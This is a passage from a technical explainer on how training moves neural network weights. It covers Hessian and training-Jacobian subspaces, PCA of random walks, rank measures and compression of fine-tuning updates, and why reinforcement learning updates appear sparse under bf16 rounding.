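Belrose and Scherlis measured the movement of the weights directly and found that they changed little within this bulk. A singular value of 1 doesn't show this by itself, because it would also result if training moved every starting point by the same amount. Changing the final weights along bulk directions had virtually no effect on the network's answers for ordinary test images, but it did affect the answers for images of random noise and for digits with inverted colours.

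Training restricted to bulk directions failed unless it could use about 4,000 dimensions, more than the bulk contains. Training outside the bulk worked essentially as well as ordinary training. By contrast, Song and colleagues had found that training succeeds in the bulk and fails outside it.

Both results can hold because "bulk" refers to a different set of directions in each. Song and colleagues' bulk is everything except the few most curved directions at the current weights. Belrose and Scherlis's bulk contains only the directions in which a whole training run leaves the weights unchanged. The earlier toy loss with curvatures of 4, 1, 0.01 and 0 shows the difference. The table uses the same learning rate of 0.2 and treats only the most curved direction as dominant.

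| Parameter | Curvature | Share of a starting difference left after 100 steps | In the Hessian bulk? | In the training Jacobian's bulk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 0% | No | No |
| y | 1 | 0% | Yes | No |
| q | 0.01 | 82% | Yes | No |
| z | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Training in the Hessian's bulk can succeed by moving y and q, while training in the Jacobian's bulk can move only z, which doesn't affect the loss.

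The dimension counts for the digit network support a similar conclusion. With ten dominant directions, its Hessian bulk would have 4,800 dimensions. At least 1,800 of them must lie outside the 3,000-dimensional bulk of the training Jacobian, which leaves many dimensions for learning.

Most individual directions in the Hessian bulk may still be irrelevant. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) describes a 20-step walk through a classifier's Hessian bulk that started in a random direction and left the loss nearly constant. A random direction has only a tiny component along any particular useful direction, whereas the bulk part of the gradient points in the bulk direction that lowers the loss fastest.

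Belrose and Scherlis's result is good evidence that training leaves many directions alone, at least in a very small network. The bulk was similar when the researchers changed the random starting weights or shuffled the labels, but it almost disappeared when they trained on random noise. It therefore seems to depend more on the structure of the inputs than on the task. The remaining space still has more than a third as many dimensions as the full parameter space.

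### Random walks that look low-dimensional

Researchers often look for a small subspace by saving the weights at intervals during training and applying principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions, called components, that account for as much of the variation among the saved weights as possible. If two components account for most of it, training seems to have stayed near a plane.

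Pure noise gives the same impression. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance in component k is

6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains 61 percent of the variance, and the first two together explain 76 percent. Twelve components explain about 95 percent and 66 explain about 99 percent, even though the space has billions of dimensions.

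Each position on a random walk includes all the steps before it, so early positions are close to one another and far from late ones. The first component in a PCA of the positions therefore mostly separates early from late. A thousand random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so PCA of the steps themselves would give each component only about 0.1 percent of the variance.

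PCA of the saved weights from Hoy and colleagues' ES runs would put about 61 percent of the variance along one direction, even though the runs were close to random walks in four billion dimensions.

Plots of the components can also mislead, because the components of a random walk form smooth curves with regular turning points when plotted against each other, and these are easy to mistake for stages of learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about these curves and relies on a trend in its plots only because a separate measurement of the loss supports that trend.

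A valid test has to compare the PCA result with random walks that have the same number of saved points and the same step sizes. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single input vector to make a frozen language model reproduce a growing piece of text. Between 30 and 100 components, out of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the vector's path. But 66 components would be enough for a long random walk, so these counts alone don't show that the path was unusually low-dimensional. Tarasov and colleagues also found that equally good solutions were far apart and nearly perpendicular, so the path covered only a small part of the possible solutions.

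Training may not stay in a small subspace even if its first few principal components explain more of its movement than a pure random walk's would. If a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the others look like those of an ordinary random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found roughly this pattern in a linear model and a large network, both trained on images. A stronger test is to identify the subspace from one part of training, or from another run, and check whether it captures later movement. Researchers can also remove the movement inside or outside the subspace, as Song and colleagues did.

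In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers with about 290,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. In the runs that eventually succeeded, the first component of each attention matrix's path accounted for 68 to 83 percent of the variance. The lower figure is not far above the 61 percent expected from noise, but the results were 5 to 20 standard deviations above Xu's simulated random walks, so the weights moved in a more consistent direction than chance would produce. However, when Xu suppressed the part of the gradient outside the main subspace, the networks no longer learned to solve new examples.

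## How concentrated fine-tuning updates are compared with random matrices

Researchers disagree about whether ΔW is low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates are nearly full-rank, but *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as approximately low-rank. For supervised updates, Altaf cites Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that accounting for 90 percent of an update took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has.

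Much of the conflict arises because different measures emphasise different parts of the same matrix. To interpret any of these measures, we also need its value for a random matrix, just as we need PCA of a random walk to interpret PCA of a training run.

### Five measures of rank

All five measures use the update's singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. The squares of these values add up to the update's squared norm, or energy. The share of the energy in direction i is p_i = s_i² / Σ s_j².

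- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1 percent of the largest.
- The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i), where q_i = s_i / Σ s_j. It equals the full rank when all the singular values are equal, and approaches 1 when one of them dominates.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90 percent of the energy.
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σ p_i².
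- The stable rank is 1 / p₁.

Suppose a 100 × 100 update has one singular value of 15, four of 8, fifteen of 5, thirty of 3, forty-seven of 1 and three of 0.1. Its energy is 225 + 256 + 375 + 270 + 47 + 0.03, or about 1,173. The strongest direction holds 19 percent of this, so the stable rank is 5.2. The threshold count is 97, because only the three smallest values fall below the cutoff of 0.15. The strongest 20 directions hold 856 units of energy, and reaching 90 percent of the total takes another 23 directions, so the 90% energy rank is 43.

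The table compares this update with theoretical values for a large square matrix of independent bell-curve noise, scaled to the same width.

| Measure | Made-up update | Random matrix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97 | 99 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 74 | 80 | 8% |
| 90% energy rank | 43 | 51 | 16% |
| Participation ratio | 17 | 50 | 65% |
| Stable rank | 5.2 | 25 | 79% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but about five times as concentrated as noise by stable rank. Both results are correct, because five strong directions hold 41 percent of the energy and 95 weaker ones hold the rest.

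A stable rank is hard to interpret without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to mn / (√m + √n)². A 100 × 100 random matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 25, even though it has no structure.

### The same measures on real updates

Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. The optimizer settings and the number of training tokens were about the same each time. For the noise baseline, Altaf subtracted one randomly initialised copy of the model from another.

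The table gives the results for Qwen, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices. The rank measures are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 4.0% |
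| Code update | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.8% |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 9.0% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 0.6% |

The instruction update has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise. In the matrices that compute attention queries, which are 896 wide, the average stable rank was about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. The gap was larger in SmolLM2, where the updates from ordinary text had stable ranks 10 to 17 times lower than noise. The threshold count shows much less difference, with the instruction update at 97 percent of full rank and noise at 99.6 percent, which at first led Altaf to think that fine-tuning looked almost like noise.

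The threshold count also depends on the cutoff. If it includes only singular values of at least 10 percent of the largest, it falls to 79 percent of full rank for the instruction update but only to 96 percent for noise.

Like the made-up update, the real updates have a few strong directions, but the many weak ones together account for most of the energy. The instruction update remained 3.5 times below noise after Altaf removed its strongest direction, so a single outlier doesn't explain the concentration. Theories of low-rank gradients could explain the strong directions, but Altaf did not test those theories.

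Almost any trained matrix has some structure, so the pretrained weights are a harder baseline to beat than random noise. On average, the updates were also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, although the instruction update and the weights were about equally concentrated in one type of feed-forward matrix in Qwen.

The pattern also held in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their updates had 91 to 99 percent of full rank by the threshold count, but their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. For Qwen3-8B, the stable rank was about 4.5 times lower. In three of the pairs, rounding error may account for much of the threshold count.

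### Concentration without learning

Scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates in both models. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21 percent of the energy, and the stable rank was 39 times lower than for noise. A model can learn little from text in random order beyond how common each word is, and Qwen's average training loss on it was 5.4, compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text. A concentrated update is therefore not evidence that the model learned something meaningful. Altaf could not explain the result. One possible explanation was that the update mainly makes common words more likely, but the instruction and code updates also did this in later layers.

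A test with preference data had a similar result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a gradient-based method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Altaf ran it on 10,000 pairs, then ran it again after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of them, so that there was no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, no better than chance. But the two models' updates had nearly the same stable rank, at 5.3 and 5.5 percent of the maximum.

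A concentrated difference between two models doesn't even show that one descends from the other. Altaf compared a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with what appeared to be its base model. The cosine between the two sets of weights was zero, so the models were unrelated. Their difference still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update. Its stable rank was 7.7 percent of the maximum, compared with 8.0 percent for the difference from the real base model and 33.6 percent for noise.

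Measuring the full weight matrix W instead of ΔW makes the problem worse. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely change the singular values of W, even when they change what the model does. Any small update would do the same, because no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW.

Altaf cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who took the nearly constant effective rank of W as evidence that this kind of training is superficial. To test that reading, Altaf added random noise of the same size as the real update to each matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model. The noise changed the effective rank of W by only 0.5 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. The real update, which turned the base model into a working assistant, changed the effective rank by 0.13 percent. Effective rank therefore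 can't show whether training was superficial, because it barely changes even when the model loses most of its accuracy on GSM8K.

### Changing a single fact

Some updates have low rank even when measured by counting directions. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a model with 31 million parameters on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, then fine-tuned all its weights to change one of those facts. Fewer than 40 of 256 possible directions held 95 percent of the energy in the weight changes, compared with about 156 for a random square matrix of that width.

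The structure of the gradient may explain this concentration. Each token contributes one rank-one matrix to the gradient, and the fine-tuning data repeated the new fact 250 times, so many of these matrices came from nearly identical inputs. The data also included facts that were meant to stay the same, but the model already knew most of them, so its errors on them were probably small.

The rank was much higher when the researchers changed ten facts or made the model forget a whole category of facts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning more, because the data for ten edits was also ten times as large. Altaf found that the amount of training matters too, since training Qwen on more code raised the stable rank of its update from 9.4 to 11.4 percent of the maximum.

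An edit can need fewer directions than the measured rank of its full fine-tuning update. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 could make the same change to ten facts as full fine-tuning, which produced an update of much higher rank. For the larger changes, training only some of the model's blocks lowered the rank of the updates, in some cases by a factor of ten. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the rank of a full fine-tuning update is a poor guide to choosing the rank of an adapter.

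### Compressible but not low-rank

If a fine-tuned model works with only part of its update, engineers can store the base model once and keep a small file for each fine-tuned version. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept only the sign of each weight's change, replacing each matrix's update ΔW with a matrix of +1s and −1s multiplied by a single scale. Each scale started as the average size of the changes in its matrix. *BitDelta* then adjusted the scales so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model.

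For comparison, they kept only the strongest 16 or 128 directions of each matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of signs takes up 16.8 million bits, exactly as much as a rank-128 approximation of a matrix that size stored in 16-bit numbers. The table gives the results for Llama 2-7B Chat on GSM8K and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten.

| What remains of the update | GSM8K accuracy | MT-Bench score |
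|---|---|---|
| All of it | 22.7% | 6.56 |
| Signs and scales | 20.2% | 6.47 |
| 128 directions | 11.8% | 5.85 |
| 16 directions | 5.1% | 4.99 |
| None of it (base model) | 13.6% | not reported |

Before the final adjustment, the sign version and the 128-direction version scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 18.3 and 17.8 percent, but the sign version already scored higher on MT-Bench.

A matrix is low-rank if a few directions can reproduce it, and compressible if a short description of any kind can reproduce it or its effect. Every low-rank matrix is compressible, but many compressible matrices are not low-rank. For example, a matrix of random signs needs only one bit per weight, but it generally has full rank and the same stable rank as noise. If the changes in ΔW follow a bell curve, the matrix of their signs has a cosine of 0.80 with ΔW, regardless of the rank of ΔW.

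ES updates can be described compactly even when they are spread across many weights and directions. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the first 100 steps combined 3,000 random vectors. A computer can regenerate each vector from a short number called a seed, so 3,000 seeds and scores are enough to reconstruct the update, apart from rounding error. The seeds and scores take up tens of kilobytes, whereas the update takes up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. But the update changes nearly every weight, and its matrices have an average stable rank of about 1,100.

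*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that small errors in BitDelta's scale, the average size of the changes, can noticeably reduce performance, and that storing more bits per weight improves it.

### Discarding changes at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, a method that uses even less information about the update. It sets a share p of the changes, chosen at random, to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Models fine-tuned on example answers typically kept their performance with 90 percent of the changes removed. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still performed well with 99 percent removed, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

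DARE keeps a random 1 percent of the changes and makes them 100 times larger, so the new update is about ten times as long as the original and has a cosine of only 0.1 with it. About 99 percent of the new update's squared length is random error. The useful effect survives because each output of a layer adds up contributions from thousands of weights. The rescaling keeps the expected total the same, and many of the errors cancel out. DARE therefore shows that a large model can tolerate a lot of noise in its weights, as it does with ES, but it doesn't show that the original update was sparse or that only 1 percent of its changes mattered.

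Yu and colleagues found a limit to this tolerance. DARE works when most changes are smaller than about 0.002, but it failed on a coding model whose weights differed from those of Llama 2 by much more, often by over 0.01, because its developers had trained it on a vast amount of code. Resetting only 10 percent of the changes reduced the model's accuracy on a programming test from 63 percent to zero. The random error was only a third as long as the update, but the update was so large that the error still ruined the model.

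Later methods combine several kinds of compression. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) describes one that rounds the changes to 4 bits, discards 95 to 97 percent of them, and rescales the rest by less than DARE would to limit the random error. This method made the updates of fine-tuned Llama 2 models 80 to 133 times smaller with no loss in average performance.

Recent models are harder to compress because they receive more fine-tuning. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of mathematics examples for Llama 3.1 8B from 100,000 to 14 million, and the average change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021. Compression that removes the same fraction of a larger update leaves a larger error. In a test on five heavily trained models, storing only the signs of the weight changes lost 56 percent of performance, and a low-rank approximation of the same size lost 59 percent.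 At twice that size, storing the signs plus a low-rank approximation of the remaining error lost only 6 percent, while a purely low-rank approximation lost 36 percent.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

Reinforcement learning provides the strongest evidence that a low-rank part of an update can account for its effect. Cai and colleagues replaced each ΔW with its strongest direction alone, enlarged to match the size of the full update. Across many models, this kept an average of about 99 percent of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. It didn't work for SFT, which needed many more directions.

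The 99 percent figure is a ratio of final accuracies, so it can overstate how much of the improvement survives. If training raised accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the original model would already score 88 percent on this measure. But the researchers also tested each direction separately, and the strongest outperformed each of the others, which is better evidence that it matters.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the tail, meaning all the directions except the strongest, held almost all the update's energy, so the update itself does not have rank one. The strongest direction was too small to have much effect unless it was enlarged. Keeping only that direction also usually lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, following instructions and safety. They infer that the tail preserves these other abilities.

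Their results also fit another explanation, that the enlarged direction causes some of the damage. One reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.4 percent on safety, and 73.2 percent with only the strongest direction of its update. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was probably its starting point, scored 78.3 percent. If it was the starting point, discarding the entire update would have preserved safety better than keeping the enlarged direction, so the missing tail can't be the whole explanation.

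Removing directions without enlarging the rest avoids this problem. When Altaf deleted the weakest directions of Qwen3-0.6B's update, which together held 1.1 percent of its energy, accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems did not measurably change. Deleting enough directions to remove 59 percent of the energy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 59.3 percent. On the full test, shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy from 62.3 to 65.8 percent. Halving only the weaker directions shortened the update by the same amount but had no clear effect.

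## Why reinforcement learning appears to change few weights

Singular values describe the change to a whole matrix, but researchers can also count how many individual weights changed during training. By this count, reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, while SFT changes nearly all of them. Both methods follow gradients, so gradients alone can't explain the difference. Much of the difference arises because reinforcement learning uses smaller steps, and models store their weights in a format too coarse to record those steps.

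### The changed weights as a subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of ten released models before and after fine-tuning. Across the ten models, developers had used seven algorithms that the researchers class as reinforcement learning, including GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 percent in SFT models. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the normalization layers were the only layers that barely changed.

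The researchers called the changed weights a subnetwork and tested whether the others mattered. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. Freezing most of the weights did not lower the scores. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 percent on five tests, compared with 40.3 percent for the first. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores the intermediate steps of a solution, the second model scored 72.2 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 percent for the first.

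The two models also had similar weights: 94.0 percent agreed to within 0.00001 with DPO, and 90.5 percent with PRIME. But freezing the weights outside the subnetwork guaranteed that those would agree. If the subnetworks were about as large as those in the released DPO and PRIME models, roughly a third of the trained weights in the DPO model and 40 percent in the PRIME model differed by more than 0.00001.

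This test didn't compare the subnetwork with randomly chosen weights. According to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), random sparse subnetworks are also sufficient for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. If so, the success of the second training run doesn't show that the subnetwork was special.

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the sparsity by changing one part of the training at a time. GRPO left 69.8 percent of the weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8 percent without one, so the penalty was not the cause. They concluded that the main cause is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability, such as its own answers, because such text requires little change to the weights. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 percent unchanged.

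### Counting changes in a coarse number format

The released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. It is stored as 0.02002, and the values on either side are 0.01990 and 0.02014. Rounding to the nearest value therefore erases any single change smaller than about 0.00006. Near 0.001 the values are 16 times closer together, so a change of 0.000004 is large enough to alter the stored value.

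A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 does not suit this format because it is wider than the gaps between very small stored values, so it misses some real changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also give results for stricter tolerances, and for some models these differ greatly from the results at 0.00001.

| Model | Method | Unchanged to within 0.00001 | Unchanged to within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
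| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B (Math-Shepherd) | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a relative test, which counts a weight as unchanged if its old and new values differ by no more than 0.1 percent of the larger one. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39 percent, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value stays the same.

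By this test, reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6 and 18.8 percent. Two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy in mathematics, but SFT left 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3 percent. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a long time on varied tasks.

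Even the lowest figure for reinforcement learning was nearly twice the highest for SFT, so the contrast between them survives a better test.

### Dense gradients and invisible steps

Weight updates can be sparse even when almost every weight has a nonzero gradient. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports this for five models trained with GRPO on mathematics. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent of the bf16 values did not change from one step to the next.

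The training software, like most, keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The optimizer updates this copy, and the model runs on a version rounded to bf16. Each step of Adam, the optimizer used, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.000003. A step changes the bf16 value only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight, so most steps were too small. The master copy still keeps these small changes, and they can add up to a change in the bf16 value later.

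Other teams have measured the same effect. In *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27 percent of the weights that moved in the 32-bit copy during a step also changed in bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of a 30-billion-parameter model's bf16 values changed between synchronizations, under five kinds of reinforcement learning. The share rose to 2.4 percent with a finer number format. Engineers can therefore send only the changed values to the computers that generate answers. Miahi and Belilovsky found that this cut the network traffic for these updates by more than a factor of 100.

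Mukherjee and other researchers have since accepted that rounding is part of the cause. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) attributes the sparsity to very small updates combined with rounding, and notes that gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited precision.

Without a 32-bit copy of the weights, small steps can't accumulate, because rounding erases each one before the next. In a first round of fine-tuning runs, Altaf stored the weights only in bf16, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. With 32-bit storage, at most about 0.001 percent stayed the same. These experiments mostly used supervised training on ordinary text, so the weight changes from SFT can also look extremely sparse if the format is coarse enough.

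Rounding also affects training, because the model answers questions with the rounded weights. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in bf16 needs more steps to reach the same reward than in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. Rounding randomly made bf16 training as fast as fp16 training. With this method, a weight that is a tenth of the way from one bf16 value to the next rounds up a tenth of the time, so small changes have the right effect on average.

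If rounding hides small changes, larger steps or higher-precision storage should reveal them. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in which sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage, although accuracy did not improve.

### How much the learning rate explains

The released models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were trained at very different learning rates. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the rates and found a median of 0.000005 for the SFT models and 0.0000005 for the others. For the Eurus 2 model, the learning rate was 40 times as high in SFT as in reinforcement learning.

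A simple calculation shows how much sparsity small steps alone could produce. Suppose the starting weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, each update moves every weight up or down at random by exactly the learning rate, and a 32-bit copy accumulates the changes. After 1,200 updates, about as many as in one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, a typical weight is about 35 times the learning rate away from its starting value. The table shows how many of the bf16 values would be the same as at the start, and how many updates it would take to change a stored weight near 0.02 if every update pushed it the same way.

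| Learning rate | Updates needed with a steady push | Unchanged after 1,200 random updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 123 | 80% |
| 0.000001 | 62 | 64% |
| 0.000005 | 13 | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 7 | 10% |

Random updates that taught the model nothing would leave 64 to 80 percent of the weights unchanged at learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, and 10 to 20 percent at those typical of SFT. The measured shares are similar. Real updates are not purely random, and their number varies between models, but finding about 70 percent of the weights unchanged is not evidence that training avoided most of them. By comparison, a single ES step in Hoy and colleagues' experiment moved a typical weight by 0.00014, enough to change a stored value near 0.02.

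Piskorz and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate directly by training small student models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers. In some runs the student generated the training answers, as in reinforcement learning, and in others the teacher did, as in much SFT. The researchers could change the source of the answers while keeping everything else the same.

At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85 to 90 percent of the weights changed by less than 0.000001, compared with 52 to 60 percent at 0.00005. Whether the answers came from the student or the teacher made much less difference, and in every matched comparison the teacher's answers produced updates at least as sparse as the student's. This is the best evidence against the idea that training on a model's own answers causes sparsity, although the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a teacher rather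 than from rewards. The shares of nearly unchanged weights are far higher than the random-update calculation predicts. One possible reason is that the students' weights had no 32-bit copy, in which case rounding would have erased most individual steps.

The learning rate doesn't explain every case. Developers trained one Mistral model with ORPO, a method for training on preference data, at a rate of 0.000008. That is higher than the rate for the Tulu SFT models, yet about 73 percent of the Mistral model's stored weights stayed the same. The length of training or the storage format may explain this, but the published comparisons don't separate their effects.

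Practitioners also have a good reason to use small steps in reinforcement learning, because GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. The difference in sparsity between reinforcement learning and SFT therefore occurs in practice, even if most of it would disappear at equal learning rates.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Their software kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, so any weight that training consistently pushed in one direction would eventually have changed in bf16 too. They propose that three "gates" determine which changes become visible.

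The first gate limits how much each step can change the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own recent answers, and clipping discourages large changes in token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the KL divergence between the model before and after a step is at most some small number K. For a short step Δ, this divergence is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

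where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. If this sensitivity is at least μ in every direction available to the step, the divergence is at least ½μ‖Δ‖². It can't exceed K, so

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

With K = 0.0002 and μ = 0.04, the step can be at most 0.1 units long. With the same K and μ = 0.0004, it can be at most 1 unit long.

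The bound is weakest where it is most needed, along directions that don't affect the outputs at all. In those directions μ is zero, so a step can have any length. Gradient-based training therefore doesn't drift along them because they have no gradient, not because KL divergence is limited. The bound also limits the length of a step rather than the number of weights it changes. It applies to only one step at a time, and in one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, the divergence from the original model rose steadily throughout training.

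The second gate concerns the direction of a small update. A pretrained weight matrix W has some singular directions that are much stronger than others, and Zhu and colleagues use a standard theorem to show that a small update ΔW can rotate the strongest ones only slightly. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap in W's singular values between the strong directions and the rest. If the update's largest singular value is 0.02 and the gap is 2, the rotation is at most 0.6 degrees.

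The researchers infer from this that reinforcement learning favours directions of low curvature. But the theorem applies to any update of the same size, including random noise, so it doesn't determine an update's direction. In the models they examined, reinforcement learning rotated the strong directions less than SFT did, but this may be because its updates were smaller.

The third gate is rounding. The count includes only weights whose changes are large enough, relative to the weights' sizes, to remain after rounding.

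To test the second gate, Zhu and colleagues identified each matrix's "principal weights" as a stand-in for directions of high curvature. They rebuilt the matrix from only its strongest singular directions and selected the largest entries of the result. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the smallest weights. Rounding would also produce this pattern, because a large weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves.

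They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different groups of weights frozen. After 320 steps, the model averaged 53.8 percent on four mathematics tests when only the principal half of the weights could change, 55.4 percent when only the other half could, and 57.4 percent when all of them could. This is better evidence than the overlap, because the two halves were equal in size and the researchers measured accuracy rather than visible changes. Rounding could still contribute to the gap between the halves, since a model running in bf16 benefits less from small changes to its larger weights.

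### The same places in different runs

Even if sparsity comes mostly from small steps and rounding, we might still learn something about training from which weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from the same model with different random seeds. About 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When the data and the algorithm differed as well, the overlap was still well above chance.

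Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined most closely, this ratio was about 0.58 for most matrices, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns, which appeared early in training and stayed in place while more weights changed.

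Rounding could produce most of this overlap, because small weights are the easiest to change in every run. In the random-update calculation with a learning rate of 0.000001, two independent runs would have about 63 percent of their changed weights in common, compared with 36 percent if the changes fell on weights at random. For runs in which as many weights changed as in Zhu and colleagues' models, the calculation gives a ratio of about 0.55. The calculation is only rough, because it treats all the weights as draws from a single bell curve. But it means that an overlap above chance doesn't show that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on particular weights. A fairer comparison would measure the overlap among weights of similar size.

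Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the pretrained weights by rearranging them without changing what the model does. In an attention layer, the output of the value matrix later passes through the output matrix. They rotated the value matrix's output and adjusted the output matrix to cancel the rotation. This changes the individual weights. For example, rotating the pair (0.03, 0) by 45 degrees turns it into (0.021, 0.021). In one of the two layers they altered, they also reordered the attention heads.

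They then trained the altered model and compared it with an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. The model's behaviour and the training task had not changed, so the locations of the changes depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged.

The researchers take this as strong evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rounding could also explain the result, because the rotation changes which weights are large and which are small. The rotation would also move the weight changes to different places even if training made exactly the same improvement to the altered model.

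Two runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions, as two independent random walks would, so this overlap doesn't show that they learned the same thing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning updates are sparser than SFT updates in bf16, and that they become denser as training continues. It also reports that the updates of two reinforcement learning models were nearly perpendicular in each layer, while SFT models moved along shared directions.

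### Where the largest gradients fall

The gradients give evidence of a pattern that doesn't depend on which bf16 values change. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measured how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight. The Fisher information F_i for weight i is the squared slope of an answer's log probability with respect to that weight, averaged over answers the model generates. It doesn't depend on the reward.

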